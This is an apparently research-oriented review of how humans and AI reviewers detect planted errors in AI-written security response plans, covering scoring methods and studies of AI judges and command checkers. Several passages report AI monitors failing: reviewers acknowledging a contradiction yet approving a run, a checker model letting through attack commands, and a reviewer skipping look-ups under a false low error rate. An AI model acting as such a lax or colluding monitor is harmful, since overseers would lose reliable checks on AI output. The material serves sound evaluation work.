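**Severity.** Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions in 257 AI research papers. At first they picked sentences at random, but some of the errors affected a claim in the abstract and others a minor technical detail. They then had a model map each paper as a network of claims and supporting evidence, and graded each contradiction by the number of links between it and a main claim. Errors in a procedure are better graded by their consequences. Before any reader sees the plan, specialists could estimate how many hours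 of work each error would waste and whether anyone could undo the damage. The memory lost in step 2 cannot be recovered, whereas the missing menu item in step 6 may delay the reader only a few minutes if they stop to look it up.

Where the procedure allows it, researchers should place the same error early for some readers and late for others. Otherwise, a low detection rate on page 6 might only mean that page 6 contained the harder errors. For contradictions, researchers can also vary the distance between the two statements.

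Choosing how many errors to plant in each plan is difficult. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, that is a reason to plant only one, but then each reading gives only one chance of a detection. Most readers could get plans with one error or none, and a smaller group could get plans with five, to test whether the detection rate changes.

### Whether to warn readers

A neutral question such as "Is this plan ready to use?" measures how often readers notice errors when nobody has told them to look for any. An instruction to find errors measures something closer to the best they can do. Randomly assigning readers to one or the other would show how much the two rates differ. A third group could get a general warning like the ones chatbots display.

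Telling readers how common errors are could by itself affect the result. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, in which the reviewers were AI models, not people. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Each brief contained either no errors or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or with two digits swapped. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost.

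In one part of the experiment, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) had an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model looked something up in every brief and caught all 12 errors. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. Adding a warning to treat claims about the writer's track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but still looked nothing up. Across all three versions, the model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that revealed the error (20 of 20). The false rate therefore reduced how much the model checked, but there was no sign that it affected how well the model judged what it found.

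The model was partly calculating from the numbers in its instructions. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the review loses an average of 18 minutes, while looking up all nine lines takes 27. People don't usually have such exact figures, and they may react less strongly. Still, researchers should leave error rates out of the instructions unless they want to study the effect of stating one.

Nobody should carry out a flawed step on a real system. After the session, researchers should tell readers which steps were wrong so that no one applies a planted error at work.

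### Scoring the answers

Readers mark each step they doubt, explain the problem, and write what they would do instead. Researchers can then score three things separately: whether the reader detected a problem at all, whether they located it, and whether their correction would work. The answer key has to define these before the study begins. For three of the errors in the server plan, it might say:

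| Planted error | Located | Explained | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart before the memory copy | Marks step 2 | The restart clears the memory | Copies the memory first and leaves out the restart |
| Active sessions left open | Marks step 4, or reports a missing step after it | The intruder may still be signed in | Adds an instruction to end all sessions |
| 90 days against 30 | Marks either figure | The two figures conflict | Exports the logs now, or checks the log service's setting |

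A reader's explanation shows whether they objected for the right reason. In the astrophysics test, the main AI reviewer rejected 46 planted defects and correctly identified the defect in 44 of those cases. Readers with less knowledge might more often reject a planted defect for the wrong reason.

An error can make more than one passage wrong, so Xi and colleagues gave credit for finding any of them, including those they had not edited. They also allowed each model to report at most ten passages of limited length, so that it could not succeed by marking the whole paper. In a study of people, a false alarm rate discourages marking everything and does not hint at how many errors there are.

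At least two people should score the answers, without knowing which version or instructions each reader had. The right score is not always obvious. In a check of Xi and colleagues' results, two annotators disagreed in 32 of 285 cases (11%) about whether a model had found the planted error. If a reader reports a problem that is not in the answer key, the security specialists should examine it before anyone counts it as a false alarm.

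Researchers comparing two ways of reviewing, such as with and without a checklist, also need to record how long each takes. Lijo proposes dividing the difference in time by the difference in missed errors. If a checklist adds 20 minutes to each review and prevents five missed errors per 100 plans, preventing one error takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 minutes of extra reading. The checklist is worthwhile if following a wrong step would be worse than losing that much time, which each organisation has to judge for itself.

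### Sensitivity and readiness to object

To separate readers' skill from their suspicion, researchers calculate sensitivity (d′) and a companion measure, *c*. Both come from signal detection theory, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas as

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the detection rate and *F* is the false alarm rate. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives the point that has that proportion of the curve to its left. Half of the curve lies to the left of the centre, so *z*(0.50) = 0. About 16% lies more than one standard deviation below the centre, so *z*(0.16) is about −1, and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

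Signal detection theory assumes that every step causes some suspicion in the reader. The amounts for correct steps form one bell curve, and the amounts for wrong steps form another of the same width, usually further to the right. The reader reports any step whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. It is positive when the reader is reluctant to report steps and negative when they report them readily.

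Here are two invented groups of readers:

| Group | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.52 | −1.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Group B catches twice as many errors as group A because it objects more readily, but it is worse at telling wrong steps from correct ones. If group A objected readily enough to match group B's false alarm rate of 40%, it would catch about 69% of the errors.

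Group B could still be more useful to the office manager. In a plan with 40 correct steps and five wrong ones, its readers would catch an average of three errors and raise 16 false alarms, compared with 1.5 errors and four false alarms for group A. That is eight additional false alarms for each additional error caught, which may be worthwhile if the error would destroy evidence. With only one wrong step among the 45, there would be 44 additional false alarms per additional error caught. The formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also depends on the ratio of correct to wrong material and on the harms and benefits of each outcome. Researchers can therefore report *c*, but they should not call readers too trusting or too suspicious without stating what they assume about those harms.

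*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) uses these measures with people. During the training, intelligence analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, so they might just have learned to answer "AI-generated" more often. But their d′ rose by 0.36, while the small shift in *c* was not statistically significant, so they seem to have got better at telling the images apart. A course on checking response plans would need the same analysis.

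The value of *z* is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, and such rates are common when a document has few errors. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of items. In the first section's example, the colleague who reported four of five wrong steps and two of 40 correct ones gets *H* = 4.5/6 and *F* = 2.5/41, for a d′ of about 2.2. The colleague who reported all five wrong steps and 30 of the 40 correct ones gets *H* = 5.5/6 and *F* = 30.5/41, for a d′ of about 0.7. With so few errors, either value could easily change on another plan, so researchers should estimate sensitivity from several documents.

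Using more documents is also better than collecting more readings of the same ones. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI methods for reviewing code on eight cases, with three runs per case. When each method's 24 runs were treated as independent, two comparisons looked statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.019. When Kwon accounted for the repeated cases, the values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, and neither was significant. The repeated runs added little because they usually agreed. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and method, either all three runs found the defect or none did.

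People vary more than repeated runs of one model, so additional readers help. But having 300 people read the server plan would mainly give a precise estimate for the five errors in that plan. Kwon estimates that the code study needed 12 to 25 cases, so 12 procedures is a sensible minimum here too.

### Errors nobody planted

Even after two specialists have checked a procedure, some natural errors may remain. The overlap between the specialists' findings gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the first finds six errors, the second finds five, and three of these are the same. The second specialist found three of the first one's six, which suggests a detection rate of about 50%. If the five errors that the second one found are about half of the total, there are about ten:

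*N* ≈ (6 × 5) / 3 = 10

Together they found eight different errors (6 + 5 − 3), so about two remain.

The estimate depends heavily on how many errors both specialists found. It would be 15 if they had two in common and 7.5 if they had four. False alarms also inflate it. If each specialist had added one, the calculation would give (7 × 6) / 3 = 14. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error and decide whether two differently worded comments refer to the same error.

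The method assumes that the errors are about equally easy to find and that the specialists work independently. If some errors are hard for everyone, the estimate will be too low. For example, a plan might have 20 errors, ten of which neither specialist can detect. If one specialist finds 60% of the detectable errors and the other finds 50%, they will find about six and five, with three in common. These are the same counts as before, so the estimate is still ten, but 12 errors remain unfound instead of two.

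Blind spots like this are common among AI reviewers. All the systems Litvak tested missed the same seven errors out of 100, and all seven were omissions. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), none of five models found anything in 19 of the 150 code samples. The experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that people can have blind spots too, since nobody reported two of the defects.

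The estimate can also be too high if the specialists look for different things. If one concentrates on commands and the other on legal duties, they will share few findings even if they miss very little.

Planted errors can show how large these biases are. Researchers could give the specialists a plan with 20 planted errors and apply the overlap method to the ones they find. If the method estimates 14 errors, its estimate is 30% too low, and it may well underestimate natural errors by a similar share. Researchers could also estimate the number of natural errors directly from the detection rate. If readers catch 40% of the planted errors and four natural ones, a total of about ten natural errors would be consistent with that rate, assuming natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

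### A run of clean audits

When repeated checks of a model's output find no errors, an organisation can still estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *q* of all documents contains an error, the chance that *n* independent documents are all error-free is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest plausible error rate is the *q* for which this chance is 5%. For large *n*, this is approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

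Lijo applied the rule of three to the AI-written briefs in *Counting the Bandages*. 140 briefs by Claude Haiku 5.5 contained no mistakes before anyone planted errors in them, so by this rule the model's error rate for such briefs is below about 2.1%. At the prices in the experiment, looking up all nine lines is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error, so skipping the review was reasonable. About 67 clean audits would have been enough to show this.

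Lijo describes the 2.1% figure as generous because the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company accounts. Briefs based on the same accounts are not fully independent, since a model that reads a set correctly once will probably do so again. In the worst case, the 140 briefs provide no more information than 20 would, and the limit rises to about 14%. Kwon had a run of 178 claims with no errors found but declined to use the rule as a limit, partly because the claims were not independent.

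A program compared every figure in the briefs with the company's official accounts, so a clean audit meant that the figures were right. Response plans can't be checked this way, and a human auditor will miss some errors. If auditors catch only 30% of the plans that contain an error, 140 clean audits put an upper limit of about 7% on the true rate, instead of 2.1%. The organisation would need about 470 clean audits to reach the 2.1% limit.

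The rule also applies only when the audits find no errors. With one error in 140 audits, the limit is about 3.3%. The limit covers only the model and kind of document audited. Finding no errors in a model's plans for handling stolen passwords gives little evidence about its plans for handling ransomware, and a new model needs a new set of audits.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

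Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because the editing leaves traces. Teo and colleagues asked people to examine 50 of their planted contradictions, which GPT-4.1 had written. The raters judged that 34% did not flow naturally from one sentence to the next, but only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A break in the flow could help readers find the error even in an AI-written plan, where an artificial tone would not stand out.

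Lijo's briefs contain a less obvious trace, a number that appears twice because the planted error was a figure copied from another company. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors and 44–67% of each of the other kinds. Planting a wrong setting in a response plan by copying it from another step could create the same clue.

Several results suggest that tests with planted errors overstate detection, although they all concern AI reviewers. In the code-review comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the best model scored far lower on real bugs than on planted ones. But the real code changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines instead of five, so length may explain part of the gap. Teo and colleagues state that every system they tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions, but by their own figures one system found a larger share of the errors in withdrawn papers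 than of the planted ones. The withdrawn papers also came mostly from mathematics and physics rather than AI research.

Planted errors can also be too hard to find. The method in *FLAWS* discards every error that the model found, so the remaining ones are probably harder to find than a typical mistake. A planted set can therefore overstate or understate detection, depending on how researchers made it.

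The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. If readers catch 60% of contradictions and 10% of omissions, a study with equal numbers of each will find a detection rate of 35%. But if 80% of the errors models make are omissions and the rest are contradictions, readers will catch only 20% in practice. Equal numbers are still useful for comparing types, but the overall rate should weight each type by how often it occurs in model output. For security procedures, nobody seems to have published those frequencies.

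When the specialists clean the 12 procedures during the verification stage, they will find errors that the model made itself. Researchers can put some of these back into the flawed versions, in the model's exact words, alongside planted errors of the same type and severity. If readers detect both at similar rates, the planted errors are probably a fair substitute for the model's own. The comparison can't include errors that the specialists missed, which may be the hardest to detect.

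## How well AI reviewers find planted errors

A study with human readers takes months, but the office manager can have a second AI model check the response plan in minutes. None of the tests of AI reviewers below used a security procedure, and the results apply only to the models named, some of which are old.

### What the reviewer gets and what counts as a catch

An AI reviewer receives a text, sometimes with sources to check it against, and a question such as "Does this contain an error?" It returns a verdict, a score or a list of problems. As in studies of people, researchers may count any objection to a flawed document as finding the error, or they may require the reviewer to identify the right passage or give the right reason.

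*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested AI reviewers on answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. A catch counted only if the reviewer identified the cited standard as replaced. The test also included the same citations with an earlier date, when they were still correct, so that a reviewer could not get a high score by flagging every old document.

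Models also differ in how readily they object. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviews of scientific papers with human ones. About 94% of GPT-5.4's comments were sound, but they covered only 27% of the points human reviewers raised. For Claude Opus models, 71–76% of comments were sound, and they covered 38–39% of the human reviewers' points. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people examined 25 apparent false alarms. They found that 22 were valid objections to something other than the planted error, and that none was clearly groundless.

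### Unsafe clinical actions

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested AI reviewers on the work of AI agents in a simulated medical records system. The agents looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six freely downloadable models from 2025 judged the correct and faulty runs separately: Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B.

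The main measure, *paired discrimination*, is the share of faulty runs that a reviewer flags minus the share of the matching correct runs that it flags. A reviewer that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With instructions to examine each step, the six models averaged:

| What the reviewers saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed | False alarms |
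|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the records system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The records reduced false alarms the most. A response plan alone is most like the second row, because it shows what to do but not the state of the firm's systems. So an office manager who gives the reviewer only the plan should expect many groundless objections, at least from models like these.

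Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help reviewers overall, and it made them worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a laboratory value. Sometimes the reviewer noticed the problem and approved the run anyway. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine that acknowledged a contradiction with the record. Anyone using an AI reviewer should therefore read its explanation as well as its verdict.

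With everything in the last row, overall discrimination was 0.75. The two best models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, each reached 0.81, and combining all six models raised this only to about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to the models largely missing the same errors, which is consistent with the detection rates. The average reviewer caught 84% of the errors. If misses were independent, a majority of the reviewers (at least four of the six) would catch about 94% of the errors, but a majority caught only 87%.

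Voting can reduce detection. The average reviewer caught 49% of the misreported values, but majority voting caught only 35%, because a catch doesn't count when most reviewers miss the error. Most reviewers caught false claims that an order had been placed, and voting raised detection of those from 80% to 90%.

The average reviewer flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but discrimination for this type of error was no higher than 0.74, so the reviewers must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs. They could see from the agent's actions and the records exactly what it had and had not looked up, which most reviewers of written plans can't. The high detection rate therefore doesn't clearly contradict the evidence that AI reviewers miss omissions.

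Specialist training did not guarantee that a model would catch dangerous errors either. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma 3, was the only model to miss any of the nine tenfold overdoses, and it missed four.

Even a low false alarm rate becomes a problem when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best reviewer's warnings would be right, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), based on AI reviewers in use at an education company, reports that false alarms on 1% of cases can outnumber the real failures.

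### Omissions in clinical notes

AI reviewers do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what is missing. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts of medical consultations, each with a note based on it. They had removed a fact from 293 notes and added or altered one in another 202. The model scored each note separately, under eight combinations of question, answer format and number of attempts. It scored the flawed note below the correct version 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, and 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and chance is 50%.

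In practice there is no correct version to compare with, and the results for single notes were worse. The setting that found the most omissions flagged 42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of complete notes.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Critical omissions flagged |
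|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to list, grade and check the facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% |
| One call with high reasoning effort | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% |

The first method also identifies the missing fact, while the second returns only a score. On a smaller set of notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well with the second method as GPT-5.4 did. Both methods almost always failed when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, flagging 0 and 4 of 57 such notes.

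Here too, the planted errors may have been easier to find than natural ones. With the setting that did best on omissions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.939 on facts the researchers had added or altered but 0.827 on errors physicians had curated. Part of this drop may have occurred because the physicians' texts came without transcripts, so the model had nothing to check them against.

The thresholds for flagging notes did not work on real notes from commercial products. The one-call method flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those without one. After the researchers reset the threshold, it flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of those without one. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in these methods, but they released the benchmark and the prompts.

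The office manager has no transcript to use for listing what the plan should contain, and a list based on CISA's checklists would leave out active sessions. If a security specialist added "end all active sessions" to the list, the reviewer would only have to look for that instruction, which is much easier.

### Instructions written for AI agents

Agent instruction files are the texts most like a response plan. They contain instructions in ordinary language for an AI coding agent working on a software project, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. As with a response plan, no automatic test shows whether each instruction is right.

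Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files and checked that the concerns were valid. Three AI tools then reviewed 446 of the changes, with access to the whole project. The table shows how many of the human concerns each tool also raised. The "checkable" column combines concerns about broken commands or links, wrong facts and outdated content.

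| Tool and model | All concerns (1,912) | Checkable (402) | Missing content (648) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) | 19 | 27 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) | 23 | 22 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) | 19 | 5 |

Together the tools raised 132 of the concerns, or 6.9%. They raised none of the 38 concerns about invented content, such as files that had never existed. One human objected that a file referred to an old "services" directory that did not exist. OpenCode praised the same file for its correct folder structure, because the file told the agent not to use that directory. An office manager who got such a comment would probably trust the step more, and people correct fewer errors when an AI's answer supports those errors.

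These percentages are not error detection rates, because many of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was worth having. Nobody measured how many of them a second human reviewer would have raised, and the study has no false alarm rate. But the missed concerns were not all trivial, since the files' authors acted on 71% of those with a known outcome. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the authors' reactions to help decide which concerns were valid.

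Yang and colleagues attribute the ranking of the tools to effort rather than ability, because 141 of Codex's 446 reviews (32%) were dismissals of less than 600 characters. If those reviews raised none of the human concerns, and with more effort Codex would have done as well on them as on the other 305, it would have raised about 37 concerns (25 × 446/305) instead of 25. That is still far fewer than either of the other two tools raised. On this assumption, the short reviews explain less than a third of Codex's gap to Claude Code.

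The breakdown by type suggests a better explanation, which is that the ranking depends mostly on what each tool comments on. Codex raised as many of the checkable concerns as OpenCode but fell behind on missing content and most other types. This difference is compatible with equal ability, but it isn't the same as low effort. The study can't settle the question because each tool ran a different model with its own settings.

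In tests that changed only the reasoning effort, higher effort improved detection in some cases but not all. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), high effort raised GPT-5.4's detection of the hardest wrong legal citations from 48.5% to 59.8% in court opinions and from 64.0% to 82.0% in lawyers' briefs. In the omission study, higher effort raised the score for a simple question from 0.570 to 0.670 but barely changed the score for a more elaborate prompt. Even with higher effort, detection of omissions remained at chance level when the note still stated the omitted fact elsewhere.

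### Longer documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese and several thousand words long on average. GPT-4o (2024) was the best of the models they tested in May 2025. Its overall score was 48.3, compared with 63.6 for people, on a scale that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. The two shares show a different pattern from the overall score:

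| Type of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: reports right | People: errors found | People: reports right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning, often across passages | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than people did, but most of its reports were wrong. The scoring somewhat overstates how often it was wrong, because a report also had to name the right type of error. In one case, GPT-4o found a wrong unit but called it a formatting error, so the report did not count as correct.

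The best score by any model was about 60 on industry research reports, which are short, but below 10 on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. These document types also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

In Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning manuscripts containing 145 planted errors. When asked for an ordinary review, they found 12.1% of the errors. When told to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and descriptions with the figures, they found 22.2%. Naming these comparisons helped, but the models still missed most of the errors. Half of the reviews they wrote without access to the figures described the figures anyway.

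Newer models do much better on scientific papers. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught 52. Reviewer3, a paid service, caught 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, caught 57–73% of the subtlest errors, while reviewers based on open-weight models caught fewer than 5%. The results from GPT-4o and the two older models are therefore a poor guide to what a current reviewer can find, though we can't tell exactly how much models have improved because the tests used different errors.

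### Errors that the author and the reviewer share

An AI reviewer adds nothing when it accepts the same error that the author model made. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement* and calculate its rate as

*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. With independent errors, both would accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%.

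The correlation of 0.36 was the average within a model family in one part of Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, which covered 15 open-weight models. The average between families was 0.26, which would reduce false agreement in the example only to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a reviewer that accepts 5% of false claims would reduce false agreement to 2.9%. A more accurate reviewer may therefore help more than one from a different company. In the experiments, pairing different families changed false agreement by less than one percentage point and did not always reduce it. The experimental figures come from readings of the models' internal activity. Both models judged ready-made claims, and the researchers suspect that errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's writing.

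Other tests also find shared errors:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.
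- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, even at high effort.

Several reviewers can still find more errors than one if every report counts, instead of only those that win a vote. Litvak's general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best one alone. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), only about 32% of the errors found by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or a group of smaller models were found by all of them. Counting every report also gives the reader every reviewer's false alarms.

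A faulty source can also mislead a reviewer. Shah and colleagues gave their reviewers a record of which standards had been replaced, but deleted half the entries. Of the 24 wrong citations affected by the deletions, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 without the record and one with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, although they could still read both the old standard and its replacement. Warning the reviewers that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also led to some false alarms. If the office manager gives a reviewer CISA's checklist, it should come with the same warning.

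These results suggest that a current AI reviewer could probably find the server plan's contradiction between 30 and 90 days, especially if the office manager asks it to list and compare every time limit. It could probably also find the restart before the memory copy, since CISA's published guidance warns about the lost evidence. It would need the manufacturer's current manual to find the renamed menu item, because both models may have learned the old name.

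The reviewer might flag that step 3 doesn't require a clean backup, but it could not identify which backup is clean. Step 4 contains the error that the two models are most likely to share. A strong model may well be able to state that sessions can survive a password reset, but the omission study suggests that asking "Is anything missing?" is an unreliable way to get that information. The office manager would have to ask specifically about active sessions, which requires already knowing about them.

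## Testing procedures by rules, repeated generation and trial runs

An AI reviewer reads a plan and gives an opinion, so it can easily miss omissions it wasn't told to look for. Other tests, which don't need an opinion about the prose, check the plan's actions against written rules, compare several answers to the same request, or show what happens when somebody follows the steps.

| Test | What goes in | What it checks | What comes out |
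|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rules | The plan's actions, in order | Missing, misplaced or unapproved actions | A list of broken rules, or a repaired plan |
| Command checker | One typed command | Signs of danger in that command | Run or block |
| Repeated generation | Several answers to one request | Whether the answers or their predicted results agree | An answer, or a request for help |
| Rehearsal | The plan and a copy of the system | What each step does | A record of effects and failures |
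| Table-top exercise | The plan, an invented incident and the staff involved | Whether they could make the decisions | Gaps in roles, contacts and information |
| User trial | The plan, a practice system and a non-expert | Whether that person can carry out each step | The places where they stop or go wrong |

### Rules for plans

Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, used an ordinary program to check AI-written response plans. A model received a description of an incident and chose from five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrators' passwords, block an outside address, and restore a machine. The program then applied four rules to the list:

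- If the incident shows a certain sign of remote control by an intruder, the plan must isolate the machine.
- The plan must collect evidence before restoring a machine.
- Restoring a machine requires approval.
- Isolating a machine requires approval.

When a plan breaks a rule, the program inserts the missing action or removes the unapproved one and records which rule applied. Unlike an AI reviewer, the program always gives the same result for the same plan.

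The incidents were 200 real cases from a security team in the financial sector. Two models wrote a plan for each, once with the rules in the prompt and once without, for a total of 800 plans. The share of plans that broke a rule was:

| Model | Rules not in the prompt | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Adding the rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse. The experiment doesn't show why, but the rules may have drawn the model's attention to the actions they restrict. An office manager who tells a model to "save the evidence first" still has to check that it did.

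The program removed 466 actions, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. Only the two approval rules applied, because the incidents never triggered the rule about required isolation and no plan put restoration before evidence. A separate demonstration with 18 candidate rules showed that the program can also repair the order of steps, but there is no measurement of how often models get the order wrong.

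Breaking an approval rule also doesn't mean an action was harmful. The released records contained no approvals for restoring machines, so every restoration a model proposed counted as a violation. The human analysts had no violations in 200 cases, but this was nearly guaranteed. None of their recorded tasks counted as a restoration, and the researchers inferred approval for isolation from the type of task because they had no approval logs.

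These four rules would help little with the server plan. They would stop step 3 (restoring the most recent backup) for lack of approval, without checking whether the backup is clean. They would also remove step 1 (unplugging the network cable), which is correct, unless somebody had approved it. Step 2 would pass because the plan collects evidence before restoring the server and the list of actions has no entry for a restart. Barbieri and colleagues also built a setting that keeps an unapproved action in the plan and refers it to a person, which would suit an office manager better than removing the action without notice.

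More specific rules could catch all five errors:

| Rule | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Copy the memory before any restart or shutdown | Restart first (step 2) |
| Restore only from a backup that someone has checked for signs of the intruder | Most recent backup (step 3) |
| After resetting a password, end all active sessions | Missing instruction (step 4) |
| Export the logs before starting repairs | Delayed export (step 5) |
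| Name only settings that exist in the installed version | Removed menu item (step 6) |

Someone has to know about a problem before they can write a rule for it, but a specialist only has to write the rule once. The office manager can then apply it to every new plan without understanding how sessions work.

### Rules for single commands

*CARE*, a command checker by Liu, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), examines each Linux *shell command* from an AI agent before the computer runs it. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. This checker is unrelated to the clinical experiment on omissions, which is also called CARE.

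The checker first undoes common disguises, such as encoded text. It then scores the command from 0 to 1 on four features: the kind of operation, the files it touches, its match with 139 known dangerous patterns, and its structure. The first three features each have a weight of 0.3, and the last has a weight of 0.1. The checker allows a command with a weighted total below 0.15 and blocks one with a total of 0.35 or more. If the total is in between, it blocks the command when one sign of danger is strong enough and otherwise sends it to an AI model for a decision. For example, a command that would have started a hidden script when the user's session ended scored 0.60 for the kind of operation and 0 for the other features. Its weighted total was 0.18, and the model blocked it.

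In a test with 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, the checker blocked 167 of the dangerous ones (75.9%) and three of the safe ones (0.9%). Without the AI model, it blocked the same number of dangerous commands and six safe ones (1.8%), which was not a significant difference. If 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, the full checker would catch about 76 of them, miss 24 and block 90 safe commands. Without the AI model, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.8% and false blocks to 23.1%.

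Adding the AI model to the rules made the checker less effective in another test, which used 600 attack commands. With no checker, 449 of them ran successfully in an isolated environment. With the rules alone, 224 did, but with both the rules and the model, 315 did, because the model allowed commands that the rules would have blocked. This may be partly because the same model had written the commands.

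The steps in the server plan aren't typed commands, but the checker would probably miss the errors even if they were. It checks one command at a time, so it can't detect that a restart comes before the memory copy. It also can't distinguish a clean backup from an infected one, because the command to restore them looks the same. It flags only dangerous commands, so it would pass a harmless one that fails to do its job, like the command that lists every account except the hidden ones. A tool like this could stop an agent from deleting files, but it can't be used to approve a response plan.

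### Choosing by predicted results

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu developed two methods in which a model proposes several actions and predicts the result of each. Both use a small model from 2025 with extra training on 68,000 incidents, most of them synthetic. I'll call them the simulation method and the consistency method.

The simulation method comes from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*. At each point in the response, the model proposes three actions and simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each, tracking progress on six goals: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the intruder, strengthening the system and restoring service. The method chooses the action with the shortest average recovery. An action counts as wrong if it doesn't shorten the expected recovery.

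This can fail in two ways. The first is that all the proposed actions are wrong. If each is wrong with probability *h*, independently of the others, the chance that all *N* are wrong is *h*ᴺ. To estimate *h*, someone checks *L* sample actions. The chance that the true *h* exceeds the observed share by *ε* or more is at most

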